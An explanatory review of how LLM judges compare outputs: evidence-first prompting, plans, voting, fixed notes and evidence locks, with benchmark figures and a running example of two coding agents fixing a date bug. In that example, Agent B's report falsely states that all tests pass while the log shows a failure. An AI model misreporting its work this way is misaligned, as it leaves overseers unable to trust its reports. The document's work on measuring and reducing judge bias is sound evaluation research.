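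An evaluator can also use both formats in sequence. For the date bug, the judge could first check each fix alone against the test log and reject any that fails. This would eliminate Agent B's fix before its longer report could make Agent A's two sentences seem inadequate. If both fixes passed, the judge could then compare how easy they are to maintain.

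## Does writing down evidence first make a judge less biased?

Several designs require a judge to check the evidence before comparing answers, for example by checking both fixes for the date bug against the test log. These designs are based on the hypothesis that a judge often forms a preference early, perhaps because of length or polish, and then collects facts that support it. A judge that already prefers Agent B's report might note the summary table and thorough documentation but leave out the failed test. If it had to write down the evidence before stating a preference, it would have less reason to be selective.

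Writing down evidence first could plausibly make a judge less biased, because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, so a verdict given first can shape the reasons that follow. The small judges that Villuri and colleagues tested rarely argued against their own opening verdicts. This fits the hypothesis, but a judge would also rarely argue against its opening verdict if that verdict was sound.

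Collecting evidence first addresses only one kind of error. A judge can still record the right facts and then decide against them, as often happened in the wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues read. Preventing this requires tying the verdict to the evidence. The table lists four designs, from loosest to strictest.

| Design | What the judge writes before its verdict | Where the verdict comes from |
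|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | An explanation, in the same reply | The judge's own choice |
| Plan first | Steps for the evaluation, before it reads the outputs | The judge's own choice after following the steps |
| Small questions | Answers to many narrow questions | The majority of the answers |
| Fixed notes | Notes with quotations, then scores | The sum of the scores |

PRePair also puts analysis before the verdict, but its benefit came mainly from keeping the two outputs apart.

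### Reasons before the verdict

In the simplest design, the judge gives its reasons and then its verdict in a single reply. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, revised a code-quality judge's instructions four times without raising its exact agreement with reference scores above the initial 46%. Moving the rationale ahead of the score raised agreement from 43% to 52%, a gain of five repositories out of 54. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model supplied the other reference scores.

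Soumik measured both accuracy and length preference, which shows whether they improve together. The table gives five judges' results with and without a prompt that requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A positive padding score means the judge prefers the longer of two texts with the same content.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar | Padding score |
|---|---|---|---|
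| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 65.2% | 74.0% → 87.0% | −0.12 → +0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 65.5% | 80.0% → 83.0% | +0.24 → +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.2% | 83.5% → 83.5% | +0.40 → +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.4% | 73.4% → 76.4% | −0.04 → +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 66.0% | 66.5% → 70.5% | +0.44 → +0.46 |

The analysis never lowered accuracy, but only Claude's gains were statistically significant. Part of Claude's improvement may come from declaring fewer ties. On MT-Bench, its ties fell from 98 of 400 pairs to 14. On LLMBar, every pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong.

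The analysis did not weaken any judge's preference for longer text, though with only 50 pairs, most of the changes are small enough to be chance. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The analysis did weaken some judges' preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Judges trained to reason

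Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before replying, which goes further than prompting a model for reasons. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models that can run with or without this reasoning. Turning it on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across four RewardBench categories from 79.1% to 89.7% and used 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without the rubric.

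The researchers also had another model lengthen the worse answer in pairs with a verifiable answer. The judge's consistency under this change was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, reached a less favorable conclusion about bias. They compared four reasoning models with related models that do not reason. The reasoning models were more accurate on RewardBench in all four comparisons and on JudgeBench in three. But all four did worse than the related models on BiasBench, a set of pairs designed to expose biases. DeepSeek-R1 got 65% of the pairs right, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason.

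The published percentages imply that BiasBench has only 80 pairs, 17 of which test length. DeepSeek-R1 judged 10 of those 17 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 judged 15 correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they compared different kinds of answers. Jayarao and colleagues padded answers that contained errors a judge could find by checking, and reasoning makes such errors easier to find. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' reasoning models did better than their other models on LLMBar, where one answer clearly fails to follow the instruction. They suggest that reasoning judges assess answers systematically against qualities such as detail, and so overrate answers designed to display those qualities. If so, reasoning should help a judge that can see the failed test in Agent B's log, but it could make the longer report more appealing if both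 fixes work.

### A plan before the outputs

A judge that explains itself first has still read both outputs before it writes anything, so its choice of criteria may already favor one of them. EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, avoids this by having the judge write its plan from the task alone. It has three steps:

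1. The judge reads the task and writes a plan for evaluating any response to it.
2. It reads both outputs and carries out the plan step by step.
3. It gives a verdict.

With x for the task, a and b for the outputs, z for the plan, e for its execution and y for the verdict, the probability of a verdict is:

P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) × P(e | z, x, a, b) × P(y | e, z, x, a, b)

The plan's probability, P(z | x), does not depend on the outputs a and b, so a preference between them cannot influence the plan. The preference can still influence the other two steps.

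In one example, the task was to extract a restaurant's name and type from a text. The plan included a check for information the user had not requested. One response gave the name and type, and the other added the location and price range. The judge picked the shorter response because the extra details broke the instruction. Without such a plan, a judge might have counted them as thoroughness.

EvalPlanner also involves training. For each task, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the outputs in each order. The researchers know which output is better, so they can train the model to favor attempts that reach the right verdict over those that don't.

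EvalPlanner tested its trained judge on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and wrong answers. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer does, so a judge that favors style should do worse on the hard pairs. Before the training, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 77.5% of the easy pairs and 64.8% of the hard ones. After it, the model was right on 81.1% and 84.3%, so it no longer did worse when the correct answer had the plainer style.

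It is unclear how much of this came from the plan. In a smaller experiment on RewardBench, accuracy was 84.0% before training and 86.2% after training on verdicts alone. It was 86.8% after training on successful plans and executions, and 90.5% when the model was also trained to avoid unsuccessful ones. No version was trained on good and bad reasoning without a plan, so most of the gain may come from the training method. The form of the plan also mattered, as accuracy was 83.9% when plans were limited to a list of criteria, no better than before training.

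In the same paper, Huang and colleagues propose PlanJudge, which requires no training and has the judge follow a plan to compare the answers. In one version, the judge writes its own plan after reading the question and a description of the task's category. In the combined version, the plan also draws on guidance that the researchers wrote for each category.

| Judge | BiasBench, no plan | BiasBench, own plan | BiasBench, combined plan | Length pairs right (of 17), no plan → combined | RewardBench, no plan → combined |
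|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 98.8% | 15 → 17 | 89.7% → 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 97.5% | 10 → 17 | 91.1% → 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 75.0% | 93.6% | 12 → 16 | 89.3% → 89.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5% | 83.8% | 95.0% | 9 → 16 | 91.0% → 93.1% |

The combined plan reduced bias and improved accuracy for every judge, but some of the help came from the researchers. Their guidance for ordinary chat questions describes the inferior response as "typically brief", a hint about which answers the benchmark marks as better. The prompt for carrying out the plan also includes an instruction to ignore length, which may explain part of the improvement on the length pairs unless the ordinary prompt included it too. The judges' own plans are a fairer test of planning. They helped the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but left DeepSeek-V3 unchanged on BiasBench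 and made Qwen2.5 worse.

### Many small questions

Even with a plan, the judge still makes one overall choice at the end. SESSE, a method that Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, developed at Apple, replaces that choice with a vote over narrow questions. The questions come from the judge's own past mistakes:

1. The judge compares pairs with known answers, and the system collects its errors.
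2. The judge turns the errors into questions of the form "If this condition holds, which response is better in this respect: A, B or not applicable?"
3. The system sorts the questions into 25 groups, drops near-duplicate groups and selects varied questions from the rest.
4. For a new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and answers their questions one at a time.
5. The output with more votes wins, and equal votes give a tie.

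Lee and colleagues compared SESSE with ordinary step-by-step judging on 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The accuracy figures leave out the pairs on which SESSE tied.

| Judge | Step-by-step judging | SESSE | Pairs on which SESSE tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

SESSE nearly matched the ordinary method with the strongest judge and was significantly worse with the other two. Leaving out ties also understates the loss. If a tie counts as half right, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy over all 1,000 pairs is about 63% with SESSE and 69% without it.

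SESSE gives a developer a record of votes that a person can check one by one. Producing this record takes about 282 calls per pair with ten questions per group, although Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only two questions per group to reach its best accuracy. The questions also can't replace running code, which Lee and colleagues identify as the main reason SESSE did worse on coding and reasoning tasks.

The experiment did not measure length preference, and there is no strong reason to expect voting to remove it. Voting reduces random errors, but the judge sees both outputs each time it answers a question, so the same preference can influence every answer. If a judge favored the longer of two equally good outputs on 60% of questions, and its answers were otherwise independent, a majority vote over 15 answers would strengthen that bias, favoring the longer output 79% of the time.

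### Notes fixed before scoring

Proof-Before-Preference, from *Faithful or Fabricated?*, is the strictest of the four designs. It separates the evidence from the scores and derives the verdict from the scores:

1. For each output and each criterion, the judge writes a short note with quotations that support it. It gives no score or verdict.
2. The notes become fixed, and the judge uses only them to score each output from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
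3. The scores are added up with equal weights, and the output with the higher total wins. The judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

The criteria are accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. For the date bug, the judge's notes and scores might look like this:

| Criterion | Note on Agent A | Score | Note on Agent B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The three changed lines handle the empty field, and the log has no failures | 5 | The report claims that "all tests pass", but the log has one failure | 2 |
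| Completeness | Two sentences, with no mention of related cases | 3 | Covers the whole date module | 5 |
| Conciseness | Describes only the change | 5 | Repeats the summary table in the text | 2 |
| Fluency | Clear | 4 | Clear and well organized | 5 |
| Total | | 17 | | 14 |

Agent A wins, and the judge notes the false claim before scoring anything. But the result depends as much on the equal weights as on the notes. Without the conciseness criterion, both agents would have 12 points, and a working fix would tie with a broken one. The judge also needs the test log to write the note on Agent B's accuracy.

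*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested the design on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither should win. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each model judged the pairs under three protocols:

- Direct judging asks for a verdict and a brief explanation.
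- Criteria-guided judging adds an instruction to consider the four criteria.
- Proof-Before-Preference requires the notes, the scores and then the verdict.

The researchers then added a cue that should not matter, such as redundant text, a more confident tone or a label for who wrote each summary. They measured its effect with an anchoring score:

Anchoring score = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts that favor the summary the cue favors, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. Suppose padding raises the padded summary's share of wins from 10% to 16%, raises the other's from 10% to 12%, and lowers ties from 80% to 72%. F is 6 points, O is 2 and T is 0, so the score is 0.75.

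The score measures direction but not size. If each change in the example were a tenth as large, the score would still be 0.75. The table therefore also gives F, the shift toward the favored summary. Each range covers the five models.

| Protocol | Padding: anchoring score | Padding: shift in points | Confident tone: anchoring score | Confident tone: shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 |
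| Criteria-guided judging | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 |

Proof-Before-Preference was the most stable protocol for both cues, and criteria-guided judging was the least stable. The paper describes criteria-guided judging as reasoning before deciding, but the published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation and has no place for notes. The protocol's instability may therefore show only that naming criteria such as completeness and fluency gives a judge more reason to reward padding and a confident tone, not that writing reasons first makes a judge less stable.

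The direct-judging scores of 0.35 to 0.70 are hard to interpret. In the published counts for the label tests, direct judges never declared a tie. Without ties, whatever one summary gains the other loses, so the score has to be close to 0 or 1. Scores in between are possible only if the judges started declaring ties when one summary was padded, or if the researchers averaged several results. The paper doesn't give the padding-test counts needed to tell which happened.

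### Why direct judging scored both 1 and 0

The label tests show how misleading the anchoring score can be. One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarizer. Direct judging scored 1.00 with "true" labels and about 0 with inverted ones. The number of times each judge chose summary 1, out of about 1,000 pairs, suggests that this difference did not come from judges trusting accurate labels and ignoring false ones.

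| Judge | Direct: no labels | Direct: true labels | Direct: inverted labels | Fixed notes: no labels | Fixed notes: true labels | Fixed notes: inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 34 | 39 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 37 | 42 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 93 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 58 | 68 | 65 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

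The direct judges moved toward summary 1 under both sets of labels. The formula treats summary 1 as the favored summary when the labels are true and summary 2 when they are inverted, so this movement scores 1 with true labels and 0 with inverted ones. The judges still shifted by 26 to 49 percentage points in the cases that scored 0.

Labels may push these judges toward summary 1 regardless of their content. Or the inverted labels may not have reached the judges as intended, since according to the paper's appendix, summary 1 had the language-model label in that test too. In either case, a score near 0 is not evidence that direct judges resist false labels.

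The counts are better evidence for Proof-Before-Preference than the anchoring scores are. With this method, the number of verdicts for summary 1 rose by at most 10 in 1,000. That 10-verdict rise, for Qwen2.5-7B under true labels, still gives an anchoring score of 0.77. This is not far below the 1.00 that the same model received under direct judging, where the change was 290 verdicts.

In another test, the judges saw the inverted labels, gave a verdict and then learned the true labels. Direct judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, while judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed 5 to 22%. Mistral-7B had chosen summary 1 every time under the inverted labels, so when it changed its verdict, it must have switched away from the summary that the true labels favor. It may have been reacting to the correction itself rather than to the labels.

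### Is the more stable judge also more accurate?

Proof-Before-Preference declared a tie on 82 to 94% of the pairs without labels. A tie is the right answer for summaries with the same content, so the protocol was both more accurate and more stable than direct judging on these pairs. But a judge that always declared a tie would do even better on this test, because it would never pick a false winner or respond to a cue. Testing whether the design is useful also requires pairs in which one summary is better. The paper includes one such comparison, between summaries by language models and by traditional systems, but does not report the results separately for the three protocols. It is therefore unknown how often Proof-Before-Preference would miss a real difference, such as the one between Agent A's working fix and Agent B's broken one.

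The ties may come from the scoring rather than the fixed notes. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested used no fixed notes, yet they tied far more often when they scored answers separately than when they compared them. A fair test of the notes would compare Proof-Before-Preference with a protocol that uses the same criteria and scores but no notes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* has no such control.

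The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. With 1,000 pairs, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the samples are independent. The large shifts under labels are therefore not due to chance, but the smallest shift under padding, 4 points, could be.

The benefit of fixed notes for a 7-billion-parameter judge also may not carry over to a current leading model, because stronger judges may have less bias to correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers from LLMBar and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

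The studies that measured both accuracy and a surface bias do not settle the question either. EvalPlanner and PlanJudge improved accuracy and reduced bias, but EvalPlanner relied on training and PlanJudge on hand-written guidance. Soumik's step-by-step prompt required neither, but it improved accuracy more clearly than it reduced any preference for length.

Proof-Before-Preference also enforces its rule less strictly than the word "lock" suggests. Its published prompt puts the document, both summaries, and the instructions for the notes, scores and verdict in one template. The judge is told to use only the notes, but it can apparently still see the original text when it assigns the scores, so a padded summary could still influence them. Removing the document and summaries before scoring would enforce the rule, but the judge could then no longer recover a fact its notes had missed.

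## What is lost when the final judge sees only the extracted evidence?

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a stricter design than Proof-Before-Preference that removes the original texts before the verdict. The judge records evidence about two answers in one call, and a second call picks the better answer from that record alone. This made the verdicts match human preferences less often and change more often when the answers swapped places.

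### What each final call can read

Singh took 500 comparisons from each of three datasets with human preferences. HelpSteer3 contains pairs of responses to the same conversation. FeedbackQA contains passages that people rated as answers to a question, and Singh paired the highest-rated passage with the lowest-rated one. CoVal contains people's rankings of four responses to each prompt, and Singh used one pair per prompt for which a majority preferred the same response.

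Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with reasoning turned on, each judged all 1,500 pairs in both orders under four protocols, for a total of 24,000 verdicts. Every protocol allowed a tie.

| Protocol | Calls | What the judge does | What the final call can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | Explains its reasoning and gives a verdict | The task and both answers |
| Structured | 1 | Lists criteria and exact evidence, compares the answers and gives a verdict | The task and both answers |
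| Evidence lock | 2 | Lists strengths, errors, evidence and criteria without naming a winner, then gives a verdict | The record only |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | Assesses each answer in a separate call, then gives a verdict | The two assessments only |

Structured judging is the best baseline for evidence lock because both require criteria and evidence. For the date bug, the locked record might mention Agent A's three-line change and Agent B's failed test. The final judge would then have to choose a winner without seeing the code, the test log or even the bug report.

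### What the locks cost

The structured and pointwise inconsistency figures below are calculated from published differences, so they could be off by 0.1 points. Token counts are averages per verdict for Claude.

| Protocol | Agreement: Claude | Agreement: GPT-5 | Order inconsistency: Claude | Order inconsistency: GPT-5 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 1,279 |
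| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 18.6% | 12.7% | 6,825 |

Asking for evidence within a single call made no clear difference. Locking the evidence lowered agreement and roughly doubled order inconsistency. It also led Claude to write more than twice as many tokens as in structured judging. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

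| Change | Agreement: Claude | Agreement: GPT-5 | Order inconsistency: Claude | Order inconsistency: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to structured | +0.7 (−0.3 to +1.7) | −0.2 (−1.1 to +0.7) | −1.5 (−3.3 to +0.3) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +1.1) |
| Standard to evidence lock | −3.6 (−5.0 to −2.1) | −5.8 (−7.2 to −4.4) | +8.1 (+5.9 to +10.2) | +7.5 (+5.5 to +9.7) |
| Standard to pointwise lock | −8.0 (−9.8 to −6.3) | −6.5 (−8.2 to −4.8) | +7.7 (+5.4 to +10.0) | +4.4 (+2.5 to +6.4) |
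| Structured to evidence lock | −4.3 (−5.7 to −2.8) | −5.6 (−7.0 to −4.2) | +9.5 (+7.4 to +11.7) | +8.0 (+5.8 to +10.2) |

The paper reports that Claude's order inconsistency rises from 10.9% under the standard protocol to 18.9%, an increase of 8 points. The increase is slightly larger, at 9.5 points, when measured from structured judging.

The two measures together suggest that the evidence lock mostly makes judges inconsistent on pairs they had judged correctly in both orders. If the judges declared no ties, a pair whose verdict changes with the order is judged correctly once and incorrectly once, so agreement equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share whose verdict changed. By this calculation, moving from structured judging to evidence lock cut the share that Claude judged correctly in both orders from about 71% to 62%, while the share it got wrong in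 both stayed at about 19%. For GPT-5, the share right in both orders fell from about 72% to 62%, and the share wrong in both rose only from about 20% to 22%.

Some of this instability may be random. Neither judge ran at a temperature of 0, and Singh did not repeat any comparison in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate position bias from chance. In pointwise lock, for example, each assessment covers one answer, so the order of the answers cannot affect it directly. The remaining inconsistency must come from the final call's sensitivity to order or from random variation between runs.

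Both judges agreed with people less often under evidence lock than under standard judging on all three datasets. The loss ranged from 2.4 points, for Claude on HelpSteer3, to 7.2 points, for GPT-5 on CoVal. Both judges lost the least on HelpSteer3 (4.2 points for GPT-5), even though it had the longest answers and so the most to leave out. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this does not show that long answers are safe to summarize. The HelpSteer3 pairs were also far shorter than two agents' trajectories, with a median of 3,128 characters for both answers together.

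### Why a record cannot add information

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, explains why a record can lose information about the right verdict but cannot add any. Let Y be the right verdict, X the task and both outputs, and R a record made from X. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem says:

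I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to language models that pass messages to each other and proves a matching result for error rates. A judge with the original outputs could write the same record and then use the best possible method for reaching a verdict from it. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than that of a judge that sees only the record, and it can be lower if the outputs contain something useful that the record leaves out.

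Suppose the record for the date bug shows that one of Agent B's tests fails, but not which one. The final judge cannot tell whether the failure concerns the empty date field or an unrelated feature that was already broken. A judge with the log could check which test failed.

The theorem applies only if the record comes entirely from the agents' outputs. If the judge also runs the test suite while collecting evidence, the record can contain a fact that neither agent reported. A judge with that record could easily beat one that had only the two outputs.

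How much a record loses depends on what its writer includes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent will estimate a 50% chance that they match, whichever type it knows. The agents can therefore settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging estimates. In the paper's test of this kind of task, combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

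A pointwise lock passes on written assessments, which can contain much more than an estimate. But whoever writes each assessment has to choose details before anyone knows which ones will decide the comparison. Chu and Shen tested a similar problem, in which one agent holds a table of service decisions and another knows which entry matters. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models found the right entry in all 100 cases when the agent with the table first learned which entry to send. They found it in 74 cases when that agent had to send as many entries as would fit.

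A judge that reads only Agent A's work may not record that every test passes, even though this detail could decide the comparison if the other agent's work fails one. This could explain why Claude lost more agreement under pointwise lock than under evidence lock, although for GPT-5 the two losses were close.

Singh also found some direct evidence that important reasons disappear. A separate model checked whether Claude's explanations contained the main reason people had given for their preference. That reason appeared in 72.1% of cases under structured judging, 65.2% under evidence lock and 62.1% under pointwise lock. No person checked the model's labels, so they are weaker evidence than the agreement figures.

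A better record writer should reduce the loss. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), one model summarized a long text and another answered questions from the summary. The answers were better when the summary kept more information about the original. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The 4 to 6 points Singh measured may therefore not apply to newer judges.

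### Why a real judge might still do better with less

The data processing inequality compares the best verdicts anyone could reach, and a real judge may fall well short of them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. In principle they contain the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds no information in the sense used by the inequality, but it makes the information usable.

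Extracting evidence can leave out facts, and the final judge may not notice that they are missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice facts missing from clinical notes. Judges were given the transcript of a consultation and scored a complete note and a flawed copy. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94% of pairs. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63%, where 50% is chance.

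The judges had the full transcript from the start, but they did better when they first listed its facts and then checked the note for each one. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The checking step could still read the note, so the result supports extracting evidence but not limiting the final judge to that evidence. It also suggests a risk in such a limit, since a judge that overlooks omissions may leave them out of the evidence it records.

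Another reason to condense is that models often use long contexts badly, as Tran and Kiela point out, so a well-organized summary could preserve information that a model would otherwise miss. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) relies on this argument. Its final judge reads the task, notes on each step and the last screen instead of the full trajectory.

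A lock could also help by hiding a feature that biases the judge. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how much better one output is. The impression combines the true quality gap, a pull toward the longer output and random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of a correct verdict is:

P(correct) = Φ((quality gap ± length pull) / noise)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The sign is plus when the better output is longer and minus when it is shorter. Let the quality gap be 1, the length pull 0.5 and the noise 1. Suppose a lock removes the length pull completely but loses enough detail to raise the noise to 1.5.

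| Judge | Better output is longer | Better output is shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the outputs | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Sees only the record | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In this example, the lock makes the judge fair to short outputs but less accurate overall. It would raise overall accuracy only if the noise stayed below about 1.13, which leaves room for very little lost detail. With a stronger bias, the lock can help despite more noise. If the length pull is 1, the judge that can read the outputs averages only 74% accuracy, and the lock improves on that up to a noise of about 1.56.

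The averages in the table assume that the longer output is better in half the pairs, and the result changes with that share. With a pull of 0.5 and a locked noise of 1.5, the lock improves accuracy only if the shorter output is better in more than about 77% of pairs. LLMBar's Neighbor subset meets this condition, since the longer answer is better in only 13% of its pairs. On such a set, the judge in the example would be right 72% of the time when it sees the outputs and 75% when it sees only the record. An evaluator who tested a lock only on pairs where length is misleading could therefore adopt it and make ordinary comparisons less accurate.

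The example favors the lock because it assumes that the record carries no length bias. The judge that collects the evidence still reads both answers, and a longer answer offers more strengths to list. The final judge could then favor the answer with the longer list.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Singh's result seems to contradict *Faithful or Fabricated?*, where fixed notes made judges much less sensitive to padding and labels, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

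| | Evidence lock | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Task | Comparing responses and answer passages | Comparing summaries of a document |
| Typical pair | People preferred one answer | Both summaries had the same content |
| Main measures | Agreement with people, and changes when the order is swapped | Changes when an irrelevant cue is added |
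| Source of the verdict | The judge's choice after reading the record | The sum of scores based on the notes |
| Final step's access to the texts | None | Apparently still in the prompt |

The choice of pairs alone could produce opposite results. If the quality gap in the worked example is 0, as in a test with equally good summaries, the judge that can read the outputs picks the longer one 69% of the time, and the locked judge picks it 50% of the time, however noisy it is. This test would show that the lock removes the bias toward longer outputs, but it couldn't show any loss of accuracy. With a quality gap of 1, the lock lowers average accuracy from 81% to 75%.

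Both findings could therefore be correct. Fixed notes may make a judge both less sensitive to irrelevant features and less able to recognize the better output. Singh's experiment is the better guide for deciding which of two agents did better, because its pairs had a preferred answer and its judges were much stronger. It does not show whether the lock reduced verbosity bias, since Singh did not measure the judges' preference for length.

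The human labels make this harder to infer from the agreement figures, because people often favor longer answers too. If they did so here, a lock that removed a judge's length preference could lower the judge's agreement with people without making its verdicts worse. Singh plans to provide the record from each stage and both answer orders, so readers should be able to check how often each protocol chose the longer answer without rerunning the judges.

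### Which change did the damage?

Evidence lock adds a call, separates the evidence from the decision, freezes the record and removes the answers, all at once. Singh acknowledges that the experiment cannot show which of these changes caused the loss, and treats missing information as only a plausible explanation.

The final call omits the task as well as the answers, so the judge may not know exactly what the user asked for. The judge is also not allowed to say which answer is better when collecting evidence, whereas structured judging compares the answers. A cautious judge might therefore leave out a useful observation such as "only Agent A's fix handles the empty field" because it comes close to naming a winner.

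Ties are another possible cause. Every pair in the experiment has a preferred answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. A thin record could therefore lower agreement by making the judges declare more ties, even if they picked the wrong answer no more often. Singh does not report how many ties each protocol produced.

Singh recommends that the final judge see both the record and the original answers. This is sensible, but none of the four protocols tested it. Structured judging comes closest, though it produces the evidence and verdict in a single call. *AgentLens* (2026) compares coding agents using a design similar to the one Singh recommends, in which the judge relies mainly on earlier reviews but can check details in both trajectories.

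An older experiment suggests that showing a model the source again can also bring back the bias. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70B trivia questions that included the user's opinion about the answer, which was often wrong. The model then rewrote each prompt to remove the opinion.

| What the model read before answering | Accuracy |
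|---|---|
| The original prompt | 62.8% |
| The original prompt and the rewritten one | 74.5% |
| The rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| A prompt that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

The lock was the model's best option here. But a trivia question fits in one sentence, so rewriting it could remove the opinion and lose almost nothing else. A record of two agents' work has to leave out much more.

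A judge can also rely too heavily on a record even when it has the sources. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from that record, so it wrongly listed the old document as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

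| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | Record presented as an unverified note | Warning that the record may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore their performance. A warning helped the three stronger judges, but it also brought back most of the false alarms they had raised without a record. Shah and colleagues therefore suspect that these judges mostly went back to ignoring the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

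That record looked like an official lookup, and a judge may rely less heavily on its own notes. Still, a developer who gives the final judge both notes and trajectories should state in the prompt that the notes may be incomplete. The developer can test whether the judge checks the trajectories by deleting a decisive fact from the notes.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A follow-up could use the same frozen record for each pair and change only what the final call reads:

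| Version | Record | Task | Original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record and task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record only | Yes | No | No |

Comparing "full access" with "answers only" would show whether the record helps. Comparing "full access" with "record and task" would isolate the loss from removing the answers, and comparing "record and task" with "record only" would isolate the loss from removing the task. Running structured judging alongside them could measure the effect of splitting the work into two calls. Another version of "full access" could test the effect of freezing the record by letting the final judge correct it before deciding.

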